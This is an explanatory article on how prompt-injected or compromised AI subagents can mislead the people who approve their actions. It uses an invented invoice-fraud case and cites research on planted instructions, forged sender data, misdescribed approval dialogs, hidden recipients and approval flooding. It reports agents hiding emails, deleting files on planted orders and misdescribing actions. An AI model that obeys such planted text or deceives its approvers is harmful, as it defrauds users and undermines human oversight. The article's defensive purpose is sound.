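# Messages from AI subagents to humans as a route for social engineering

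## Subagents, orchestrators and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a goal in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the model plans, acts through software tools and observes the outcome. One agent, the orchestrator, can divide a large task and hand the parts to other agents, called subagents.

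Some subagents can also contact a person directly, without going through the orchestrator. A subagent can ask for permission to make a payment, for example, or report a file that somebody seems to have altered. Companies build this in as a safeguard. But subagents read a lot of material written by outsiders, and anyone who can influence that material, or take over the subagent, gains a way to reach the same person. The message then comes from the company's own system, in the place where that person approves requests every day.

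The accountable human is the person who has authority over the agents' work and answers for it, such as a financial controller for payments or an on-call engineer for a server. Most writing on human oversight of AI examines whether such people can do the job well. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examine how somebody would attack them. They argue that oversight adds to a system's attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to get in or do damage. They also widen the term "attack vector", which usually means a path into a system, to include any path that makes the overseer less effective. A misleading message from a subagent fits that wider meaning even if nobody has broken into anything.

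### How the work and the messages travel

An orchestrator usually delegates by writing a prompt. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal-agent system in which the orchestrator sets out the task in ordinary language, the subagent interprets it, and the orchestrator gets back only the result. The reasoning stays in the subagent's own context window, which is the text a model has available at one time. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it also means that if a sentence in a document changes the subagent's course partway through, the orchestrator receives the conclusion without that sentence.

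Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much this way. Each subagent has its own context window, tools and permissions, and most run in the background. When one reaches an action that needs permission, the prompt appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name on it. Subagents don't have the tool that the main agent uses to ask the user multiple-choice questions. But background subagents keep any external tools the user has connected, so one with a connected email or chat tool would have a second way to reach people. If the user grants a permission for the rest of the session, it applies to the main conversation as well as to the subagent that asked.

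A permission dialog like this is one kind of human-contact channel, meaning any way for an agent to send a person a message and get a reply. Other kinds include chat messages, emails and phone notifications. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, documents a ready-made agent that collects human input by email, through Webex or Slack, or by an automatic call to a web address. Developers can also give an agent a "contact a human" tool. CodeSignal's *Completing the Human-in-the-Loop Workflow* teaches a version in which the agent calls a tool named ask_human with a question, pauses, and continues when the answer arrives. *A2H* (2026) adds a directory of people. In its worked example, an agent investigating a server crash looks up who is responsible for that kind of system, finds an engineer called Bob, and sends him a Slack question with buttons for replying.

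*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol, among the systems it examined, by which agents could recruit people for work across institutions, set priorities and verify the results. The differences between channels matter for security because they determine who writes the question and who can answer it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that when an agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, the agent controls the wording and anyone who can write in that chat can supply the "yes".

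### Approval requests, alarms and replies

An escalation is a message in which an agent hands a matter to a human. It can be an approval request, which asks permission for one specified action, or an alarm, which calls attention to a danger or wrongdoing without specifying an action to approve. Agents also ask clarifying questions, such as which of two databases to use. The approver is whoever decides on an approval request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows the approver to be a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow, and suspends the requesting agent until the answer arrives.

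*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the decision to escalate as a formula:

$$\text{Escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

Under the formula, the agent goes to a human if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Ordinary software can check the list and the spending limit without trusting the agent. The estimate of success is less reliable, at least where the agent supplies it. The formula also doesn't cover an agent that comes across evidence of fraud, which is what an alarm is for. An approver can compare an approval request with the action waiting to run, but an alarm has no pending action to compare it with, so its recipient has to find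 out whether the claim is true.

Approval requests are now common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that 15 (71%) had runtime approval, where the system pauses for the user to allow or refuse an action. Kodathala and colleagues rely on this count in their October 2026 paper. The count shows how many products offer the feature, not how often or how well people use it. Most of the 15 ask about single commands or calls, and some show almost nothing about the action beyond a request to allow it. A single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, which leads to approval fatigue, where people take less care as requests accumulate. None of the survey's five categories covers alarms, so there is no comparable figure for them.

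Some approval decisions have also moved from people to models. According to Anthropic's documentation, a classifier judges subagents' tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic announced in 2026 that this mode had become the default.

Human replies need as much attention as the agent messages that prompt them. In Anthropic's guide for developers, the user can approve an action, approve it with changes, approve it and have the choice remembered, or refuse with an explanation that the model reads and may act on. CodeSignal's ask_human tool puts the human's answer into the agent's context like any other tool output. A reply can therefore carry new instructions as well as approve an action, and somebody who can forge the reply can steer the agent. The paper *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) counts it as social engineering whether an attacker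 influences a human operator through the agent or the agent through a human intermediary.

### Planted text, and an invented case

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, granting access or doing something unsafe. It exploits their trust rather than a flaw in software. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives the example of pretexting, in which the attacker poses as somebody with a legitimate reason to ask. Prompt injection tries to change what an agent does or believes by planting text in material it reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* treats it as social engineering aimed at an AI by someone other than the user or the AI.

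OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early prompt injections were often blunt commands on a web page, while the most effective recent ones resemble social engineering. In a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, a friendly office email about restructuring mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. If an agent can write to people, an attacker can combine prompt injection with social engineering by deceiving the agent into sending a message that deceives a person.

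In this invented case, a manufacturing company uses an orchestrator to prepare its monthly supplier payments. The orchestrator gives a subagent forty invoices from one supplier to match against the company's purchase orders. The subagent can message the company's financial controller directly in the company chat to query an invoice or request approval for a change. Payments and changes to supplier records need her approval. Without the supplier's knowledge, somebody has got into its mailbox and altered an invoice for £18,400 before it went out. The attacker added a paragraph, addressed to whoever processes the invoice, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the controller must confirm the new account before today's payment run. The subagent reads the paragraph and, a few minutes later, sends the controller a polite request to approve new bank details for a supplier she has paid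 for years.

### What the controller would want to know

Before she answers, five facts would help her, and the company's auditor might want the same five afterwards:

- the sender: which agent sent the message;
- the cause: what led that agent to write;
- the content: whether what the message states is true;
- the recipient: whether it reached the right person;
- the respondent: who really answered.

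Proving any one of these leaves the others open. A digital signature can prove that the message came from the invoice subagent, but it can't show whether the subagent had read the planted paragraph.

A provenance label, which is a machine-kept record of the sources a statement was derived from, would help her more. Here it would trace the new bank details to a single invoice. That would be a good reason to phone the supplier, but it would not show whether the change was genuine, since suppliers do change banks and often announce it on an invoice. She is also unlikely to have such a label. Wang and colleagues found eight academic designs for labelling data by trustworthiness, but none of the 21 production systems they examined shows users anything similar.

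Suppose instead that she rings the supplier on a number she already has and confirms that the change of bank is genuine. The subagent might still use the same message to ask for standing permission to edit supplier records, and checking the facts would not catch that. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, starts from this problem, that an agent can prepare an accurate report and still request an action its user has not authorised.

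A directory like the one in *A2H* can send a request to the right person's account, but a colleague at her unlocked computer could still respond to it. A passkey, a cryptographic key held on her own device, gives much better evidence of who responded. Kodathala and colleagues caution that the signature proves only that her device signed a particular request, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. The device signs the request without displaying it, so the signature shows that she saw what she was signing only if the screen displayed it accurately.

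Agents also have trouble identifying who is answering them. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a red-team study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to comply, but neither independently checked whether the owner still controlled the Discord account. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the agents asked that same account to confirm its own identity.

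### Who controls what

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and which parts of the system remain trustworthy. In the invoice case, the attacker may only have planted text, or may fully control the subagent, for instance after breaking into the machine it runs on. Either way, the attacker does not control the gateway or the controller's own phone. The gateway is trusted software, outside the agent's reach, that the agent's actions and messages must pass through.

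| | Attacker who only plants text | Attacker who controls the subagent |
|---|---|---|
| The altered invoice | Controls it | Controls it, and can misreport the others |
| The subagent's messages and actions | Can influence them | Controls them |
| The chat with the controller | Can influence it through the subagent | Can read it and write in it |
| The gateway and its rules | No control | No control |
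| The controller's phone and passkey | No control | No control |

Kodathala and colleagues assume the stronger attacker, who chooses every action and every word of explanation and may also repeat requests, split an action into smaller ones or change its details after approval. This is a sensible place to start because an attacker in control of the subagent could send any message that planted text could produce, so a defence that holds against full control also covers planted text. A defence against planted text does not necessarily hold against full control. For example, training a model to ignore planted instructions does not help when an attacker is running the subagent.

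The orchestrator gets no special trust under this model. Kodathala and colleagues count the agent's memory, tools, stored credentials and host machine as within the attacker's reach, so an orchestrator on the same machine is too. If it vouches for the subagent's message, the controller gains no independent evidence.

The model also assumes that the controller is honest, though she may be tired or distracted. Ditz and colleagues use a broader scope that includes bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees. The model excludes malware on her phone and harmful payments that she knowingly approves when the screen shows them accurately. The assumption about the gateway is the most demanding for the company, because the gateway protects only what passes through it. If the subagent holds the bank credentials, it can pay the £18,400 without asking the controller.

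## How planted text becomes a message to a human

As long as payments and supplier changes need the controller's approval, the attacker in the invoice case has to get a message to her. The planted paragraph can reach her through the subagent in four ways, some of which she has a much better chance of noticing than others.

### Four routes from the invoice to the controller

The subagent may quote the paragraph, telling her that one invoice contains a note about a change of bank and copying the note out. She sees a supplier's claim with the invoice named as its source, so she can phone the supplier to check it, as with any other announcement of new bank details. Even with the source named, the attacker gains something, because the attacker's own wording reaches her inside a company tool.

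The subagent may instead restate the invoice's claim as its own finding: "The supplier has changed banks. Please approve the new account." This can happen without the model obeying any planted instruction, because summarising documents is a large part of a subagent's job. The person reading the message can't tell whether the subagent checked the claim against anything. If she asks where the information came from, the subagent can point to the invoice, which solves most of the problem.

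Asking for the source doesn't help if the planted text has corrupted the subagent's record of who said what. The record might now include a fake email in which the company's purchasing manager confirms the new account. The subagent then tells the controller, "Purchasing confirmed the change on Tuesday." When she asks for the source, the subagent relies on the same record and names the purchasing manager, so her check appears to confirm the false claim.

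The subagent may also obey a planted instruction to contact someone. The paragraph in the invoice says the controller must confirm the account before today's payment run, so the subagent writes to her, "This invoice lists new bank details. Could you confirm them before today's run?" The invoice does list new details, and querying invoices is the subagent's job. The controller could check the facts in the message and still not learn that the attacker prompted it and chose its recipient, timing and deadline.

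The routes can overlap. The polite request in the invoice case could come from a restated claim, an obeyed instruction or both, and the controller couldn't tell which from the wording.

Each route needs a different remedy. If the gateway requires subagents to include the source passage with every factual claim, a restated claim becomes a quotation again. To catch a corrupted record, the gateway would have to look for the purchasing manager's email in the mail system rather than rely on the subagent's version. To catch an obeyed instruction, the controller would need to see what the subagent read just before it wrote to her. Limiting whom a subagent may contact would do little here, since a genuine query about bank details should also go to her.

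### How often planted instructions succeed

The best recent figures on how often agents obey planted instructions come from a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the 41 scenarios. In each, an agent did an ordinary job, and the participant controlled one piece of the material it read, such as an email, a code comment or a web page.

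To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw a normal-looking list. A compromised agent can therefore mislead a person through omissions as well as through what it writes.

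Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents that call software tools, the group most like the invoice subagent, and 2.5% for coding agents. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by strategy. Several of the strategies would be familiar to anyone who has studied fraud against people:

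| Strategy in the planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fake reasoning steps for the agent to continue | 4.3% |
| Exact wording for the agent to send | 3.9% |
| Invented conversation history | 3.7% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency or an emergency | 3.3% |
| Emotional appeals | 1.6% |

The small gaps between most of these rates mean little, because a model assigned the labels, the average attempt received about four of them, and participants chose which strategies to try. The 3.4% for impersonation is therefore the success rate of attempts that included impersonation, whatever other strategies they also used. The 3.9% for dictated wording is perhaps the most worrying for the controller, because in those attempts the attacker writes the sentence that a person will read.

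The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked for the vendors' extra filters to be off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The models also date from 2025, and at least one successor resisted attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

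An attacker can succeed despite low rates by making many attempts. If 0.5% held for altered invoices, a thousand of them would produce about five successes. The attacker wouldn't need to write a thousand different texts, since one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The rates also leave out subagents that only quote or restate a false claim, because they have not carried out the attacker's instruction.

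### What has turned up on live websites

Attackers have begun to plant instructions outside competitions, though most of what researchers have found is crude. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to discard pages that only discussed the topic, and reviewed the rest by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

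*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive, or about eight pages in a million. With two further sources, the total was 15,387 instructions. Thousands of these were defensive, such as notices telling AI systems not to reuse personal information. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, also reports planted instructions from its own monitoring. Its report opens with a directive asking AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces.

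Two common patterns in the collection would affect what an agent tells a person. In 1,262 cases, the text instructed the agent to send the user to a different website. In 541, it instructed the agent to treat the page as the authoritative source on a subject and distrust all others. Khodayari and colleagues found each pattern on a single host, so these are large deployments by very few people. About 70% of all the instructions in the collection were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, so a user who opened the page to check the agent's claim would not see them.

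When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials if they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% if the page kept its structure. Converting a document to plain text is convenient for the developer, but it removes cues that help a model tell a hidden comment from the body of the page.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two more deliberate campaigns. In one, a website posed as documentation for a piece of Python software, and hidden text told visiting agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment. Four models made the payment. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency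 holdings, and its hidden text presented it as the official address. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake as legitimate in at least one version of that test.

The wallet named on the payment site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so there is no good evidence that the scam has deceived a real agent yet. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media he suspected the sums were kept small to stay within agents' usual spending limits. A $3 payment may never need human approval, but an attacker who wants £18,400 probably has to deceive a human approver. Web scans provide little evidence about that kind of attack because they don't cover private mailboxes or the invoices in them.

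### False sender details

Many defences against prompt injection look for text that works as an order, so they can miss a false record of who said what, which contains no order. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues planted text that led models to mistake an attacker's details for details from a trusted tool, such as the name of an email's sender or the record of a completed check. The agent then continued the user's task using false facts.

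One study tested an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, with or without an added defence. False data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts with no added defence and in up to 50.0% with one. The 0.7% figure comes from a fixed set of older attacks, and the competition shows that people who adapt their text succeed more often. But a company that tested its subagent only against planted instructions would have missed its vulnerability to false data.

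Human review didn't protect the agent. One defence used a second model to check whether each action fitted the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through and referred the other 14 to a person. Only one referral identified the real cause; the other 13 gave unrelated reasons, so a reviewer would have checked the wrong thing. The researchers also attacked three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three prompted the user before acting, but the reasoning they displayed repeated the false account.

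One defence stopped every attack by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting what the agent could do with data from outside. However, it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With a lighter defence, which marked trusted fields with random codes, the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks still got through.

The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the method against real victims. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed to the researchers that it works, but Woohyuk Choi said nobody had told his team of a released or planned fix.

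For messages to people, a company can get part of the benefit with less effort. The gateway can take the sender's name and the time straight from the mail server and print them beside the subagent's message. That would expose the invented email from the purchasing manager, because the server has no such email, but not the altered invoice, which did come from the supplier's mailbox.

### Through the orchestrator or straight to the controller

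The company could also remove the direct channel, so that the subagent reports to the orchestrator and the orchestrator decides what to tell the controller. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a paper on data leaks in such systems, gives a reason to do so. It states that only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system, and that a compromised subagent can do limited damage because it lacks that context. In the invoice case, the orchestrator may have the purchase orders, the details of the account the company has paid for years and the other subagents' reports, while the invoice subagent may have seen only invoices.

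Zscaler's test with the fake DeBank site somewhat supports this argument. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they lacked the genuine address, but none did when they had the official site.

A reference copy is less conclusive in the invoice case because a supplier's old and new bank accounts can both be genuine, whereas only one of two rival websites can be the official DeBank. The stored account shows the orchestrator that the details have changed, but that is already clear from the invoice. The company could also use the stored account without an orchestrator, by giving it to the subagent or having the gateway display it next to the new one.

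Evidence suggests that orchestrators often fail to act on the context they have. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as orchestrators, each with four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal while the other three worked for the user. Even when another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator adopted or carried out the harmful advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and supporting software. When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%.

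An orchestrator sees a description of each subagent, including a label showing which company's model family it belongs to, and an attacker may be able to fake that description. When researchers swapped the family labels, orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's answer nearly three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences they tried.

Orchestrators sometimes caught planted text. In one run, a fetched web page contained an instruction to delete a file. A model called Minimax-M3 recognised the instruction as untrusted and ignored it, and the file was not deleted. In a companion run, where the subagents were labelled as top-tier models, no model flagged the instruction and the harmful subagent deleted the file. The subagents also differed between the two runs, so the label may not fully explain the different outcomes.

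The same study is relevant to true warnings. Of 27,826 runs, Mao and colleagues counted 634 in which the orchestrator excluded evidence from safer answers and 1,090 in which it gave such evidence too little weight. If a subagent noticed that an invoice looked altered, an orchestrator that behaved this way could drop the warning before the controller saw it. The study did not test that situation, since its tasks end in changes to files, not messages to people. A model scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably but not perfectly with those of human experts.

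The choice between the two arrangements depends on quantities that a company could estimate for itself. Suppose that subagents produce $f$ false messages and $t$ true warnings in a year. The orchestrator passes on a share $q$ of the false messages and drops a share $r$ of the true warnings. If a delivered false message costs $C_f$ on average and a lost warning costs $C_t$, relaying is the better arrangement when

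$$(1-q)\,f\,C_f > r\,t\,C_t$$

Suppose there are ten false messages and two true warnings, and the orchestrator stops half of the false messages but also drops a quarter of the warnings. If a lost warning does as much harm as a false message, relaying is much better than sending directly (it prevents 5 units of harm and causes 0.5). If a lost warning does twenty times as much harm, sending directly is better (relaying prevents 5 units and causes 10). The formula doesn't count the fact that a false message that gets past the orchestrator appears to have its endorsement, which the controller may mistake for a second check when the orchestrator only repeated what it received.

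Having to deceive both a subagent and an orchestrator makes an attacker's job much harder only if the two models fail on different texts. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The orchestrator reads the same planted paragraph if the subagent quotes it in its report. If the subagent only restates the claim, the report may leave out the planted instruction, but it also leaves out the evidence that anyone planted the claim.

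A company can send different messages by different paths. It loses little if the orchestrator holds back a routine invoice query, because an unpaid supplier will soon get in touch. But a warning that somebody has misled the orchestrator shouldn't depend on the orchestrator for delivery. The gateway could also deliver the subagent's message unaltered, with the orchestrator's comment beside it and each labeled with its sender, so the controller can see when they disagree. But she would have more to read for every message, and the two agents might well agree if both had read the altered invoice.

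## Approval requests that misdescribe the action

In the invoice case so far, the controller has known that she was deciding whether to accept new bank details. A subagent under an attacker's control could hide this by asking her to approve "an update to the supplier's contact details" when the pending action would replace the supplier's account number. She would have no reason to phone the supplier about a change that seemed routine.

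An approval request can misdescribe an action wherever the agent writes the description that the human approves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed in 2025 that attackers can make approval dialogs look harmless even though approving them runs malicious code. Anthropic classified the report it received as informational. Microsoft closed the one it received without a fix because the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) takes the vendors' responses as a sign that the field had not yet settled what a trustworthy approval should guarantee, and proposes an answer.

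### What you see is what you sign

Weng borrows the guarantee from digital signatures. A person who signs an electronic document should see the same content that the signature covers, a requirement known as "what you see is what you sign". This requirement isn't met if the display software can show one text and pass another to the signing key. Some banking devices and hardware wallets, which hold the keys to cryptocurrency, solve this by sending the transaction details from a protected chip straight to their own screen. Malware on the owner's computer then can't alter what the owner reads there.

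Weng's version for agents, called consent integrity, has four conditions:

- truthful rendering: trusted software outside the agent produces what the person sees, working from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it;
- faithfulness: the display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data would go or whether the action would destroy something permanently, even if the agent has disguised the command;
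- trusted path: the person reads and answers over a channel that the agent can't write on, cover up or answer by itself;
- binding to execution: approval of one action can't authorise a different one.

The request about contact details lacks truthful rendering because the controller reads the subagent's description of the change. Displaying the real account number would fix that. But without binding, the subagent could still swap in another number after she approved, and without a trusted path, it could approve the change in her name.

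### Actions that software can't fully inspect

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four conditions to meet. A person can read a hardware wallet's transactions after a little decoding, but a coding agent's action may be an encoded command or a program whose effects depend on what happens when it runs. In one of Weng's examples, the agent describes an action as applying the recommended editor settings, when the command actually decodes a hidden string, downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it. Weng's prototype decodes the string and warns that the action runs code from the network. However, no software can decode every action, and compiled programs are often impossible to interpret this way.

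Weng therefore sets a target that real software could reach. The trusted software displays what it can establish about an action and marks the rest "uninspectable". It must never let a dangerous action through without either showing the danger or warning that it couldn't determine whether there was one. Weng calls such a failure a silent approval bypass. An approver who sees "uninspectable" at least knows that the lack of a warning doesn't mean the action is safe.

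The prototype doesn't reach the target. Weng tested it on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% and passed the other 10.0% as harmless. It identified a specific danger in only 405 of the commands and flagged another 792 because it couldn't inspect them. Every command it wrongly passed used a program on its list of trusted tools. Weng could shorten that list to catch more of them, but the prototype already marked 87.0% of the ordinary commands in a second catalogue as uninspectable. The prototype only analyses actions and binds approvals to them. It assumes that a trusted path exists and that the agent can't act without using it.

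The invoice subagent is an easier case if the company gives it narrow tools. A tool that changes a supplier's account number needs only the supplier and the new number, and trusted software can read both directly. If the company lets the subagent run any script on the supplier database, the display may be able to show the controller little more than the script.

### From a tool call to a signed approval

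Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway around structured tool calls of this kind and modelled it on payment rules. European rules require banks to tie the code that confirms a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. A thief who intercepts the code for a £50 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send £5,000 elsewhere.

They conclude from this that an attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and that the approval must be bound to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first requirement. An approval on the user's phone fails the second if it covers a whole session or leaves some details open.

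The gateway is called ASU, short for Agent Step-Up. "Step-up" means that it asks for approval only when a rule requires it, for instance for a payment above a set amount or a message to a new recipient. If the subagent tried to change the supplier's account number, the gateway would work as follows:

1. The subagent sends the gateway a tool call with the supplier and the new account number. It may attach an explanation.
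2. The gateway reduces the call to a canonical description, a standard record of the tool, the kind of effect, every detail of the action, and the people, accounts or files it would affect. The record also names the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the subagent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a digest of this record. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.
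4. The gateway's rules require approval, so it stores the record and gives the subagent only a reference number.
5. The controller opens an approval page on her phone. The page comes from the gateway without passing through the subagent, and it displays a trusted card generated from the stored record.
6. If she approves, the passkey on her phone signs a message that commits to the digest.
7. When the subagent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored action. If the subagent sends different details this time, the gateway refuses.

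The binding depends on two short calculations. If $\Delta$ is the canonical description, then

$$h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta)), \qquad c = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\{\text{tag}, h, id, n, g\}))$$

JCS is a standard way of writing a record that always produces identical text for identical records. $H$ is SHA-256, a widely used digest function, and $h$ is the digest of the action. The value $c$, which the phone receives for signing, combines $h$ with a label for the protocol, the reference number $id$, a random number $n$ and the digest $g$ of any standing permission the controller grants at the same time. Because $c$ includes all of these, her signature for one request isn't valid for another.

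In the second step, the gateway also removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters in an email address. Otherwise the same action could have several digests. Each tool must declare in advance which details it accepts, and the gateway rejects a call that contains any others. If a tool has no declaration, the gateway always asks for approval and notes on the card that the declaration is missing.

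An attacker who can't write the card may still try to influence it through the details of the action. For example, a long run of blank characters could push the important part off the screen, so the gateway replaces such a run with a visible marker and a count. The gateway also lists every recipient and account in the card's title, and shows agent-chosen names in a separate area so that they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

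### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues break their two requirements down into seven properties, which a company could also use to assess other products:

| Property | What it means | What it would prevent in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover up or reuse the approval | The subagent approves its own request |
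| Effect binding | The approval covers one exact action | The subagent changes the account number after approval |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | One approval pays the same invoice twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software generates the card from the action, and different actions never look the same | A bank change appears as a change of address |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the public key can verify what the controller's phone signed | The auditor has only the company's word for what her phone signed |
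| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what she agreed to | Permission to pay one supplier extends to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't win approval by asking again and again | She approves the thirtieth request to be rid of it |

A product can have some of these properties without the others. A one-time code on the controller's phone starts outside the subagent's reach, but it isn't tied to an action. If she types it into the agent's chat, an attacker there can use it for a different action. Even ASU only partly achieves the last property, since flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in simulations with its limits on.

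Scope integrity matters because approvers like to avoid repeat requests. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it. ASU offers an "allow similar" box, but the resulting permission keeps the recipient and the account fixed. The controller can allow repeated payments to one supplier up to a fixed amount, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses.

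Such permissions can still help an attacker. Kodathala and colleagues simulated attempts to use a permission for a new recipient. The permission cut the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero when the simulated approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a changed one. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them, because a single careless approval also covered later uses.

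### The hidden recipient

An approval request written by a compromised agent can mislead the user without stating anything false. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a weekly report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent, which addresses the email correctly but blind-copies the attacker. The agent then describes the action as sending the report to the boss, which is true but omits the second recipient.

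The researchers gave this description and the user's original request to 15 current language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When the researchers then gave the same models the trusted card, whose title names both recipients, all 15 refused. One model had approved because the action appeared to match the user's request exactly, but refused after seeing the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

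Language models are realistic approvers to test because companies already use them to approve agents' actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and AI reviewers that gave them little insight or control. An AI reviewer that reads only the agent's description of an action can be misled by a false one, just as a person can.

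The full test contained 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted card. With the card, however, they refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text. Every model did better with the card. The weakest model caught 13% of attacks from the description and 90% from the card.

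The 30% reflects how much evidence the descriptions contained, rather than how gullible the models are. When they saw only the description, the models caught none of the attacks that added a hidden recipient, gave a false account of the action or hid text behind blank space, because the description contained no evidence of them. They caught 96% of the attacks that used a look-alike web address, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address.

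With the card, the models did worst when the attacker changed a visible detail to something plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88% of those attacks. The controller would have the same difficulty. Even if the card accurately shows the account number that will be used, she is unlikely to notice that it's wrong unless the gateway prints the stored number beside it.

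### Who reads the card, and what else is on it

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated human approvers, replaying tasks from AgentDojo, which tests agents in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the agent described the action the user wanted while requesting the one the attacker wanted. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking for approval.

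That result assumes an approver who compares the whole card with what the task requires and never misses a difference, which Kodathala and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what a person could do. At the other extreme, they simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. For that approver, the rate was 0.54 with or without the trusted card, because the card still contained the explanation. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 0.05.

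The 15 language models behaved much more like the careful approver. When the models could see the card, removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of them. It isn't clear how closely real people would resemble the careful approver. A cautious company could leave the explanation off the card, though the controller might then not know which invoice had prompted the request. The gateway could print the invoice number from its own records instead.

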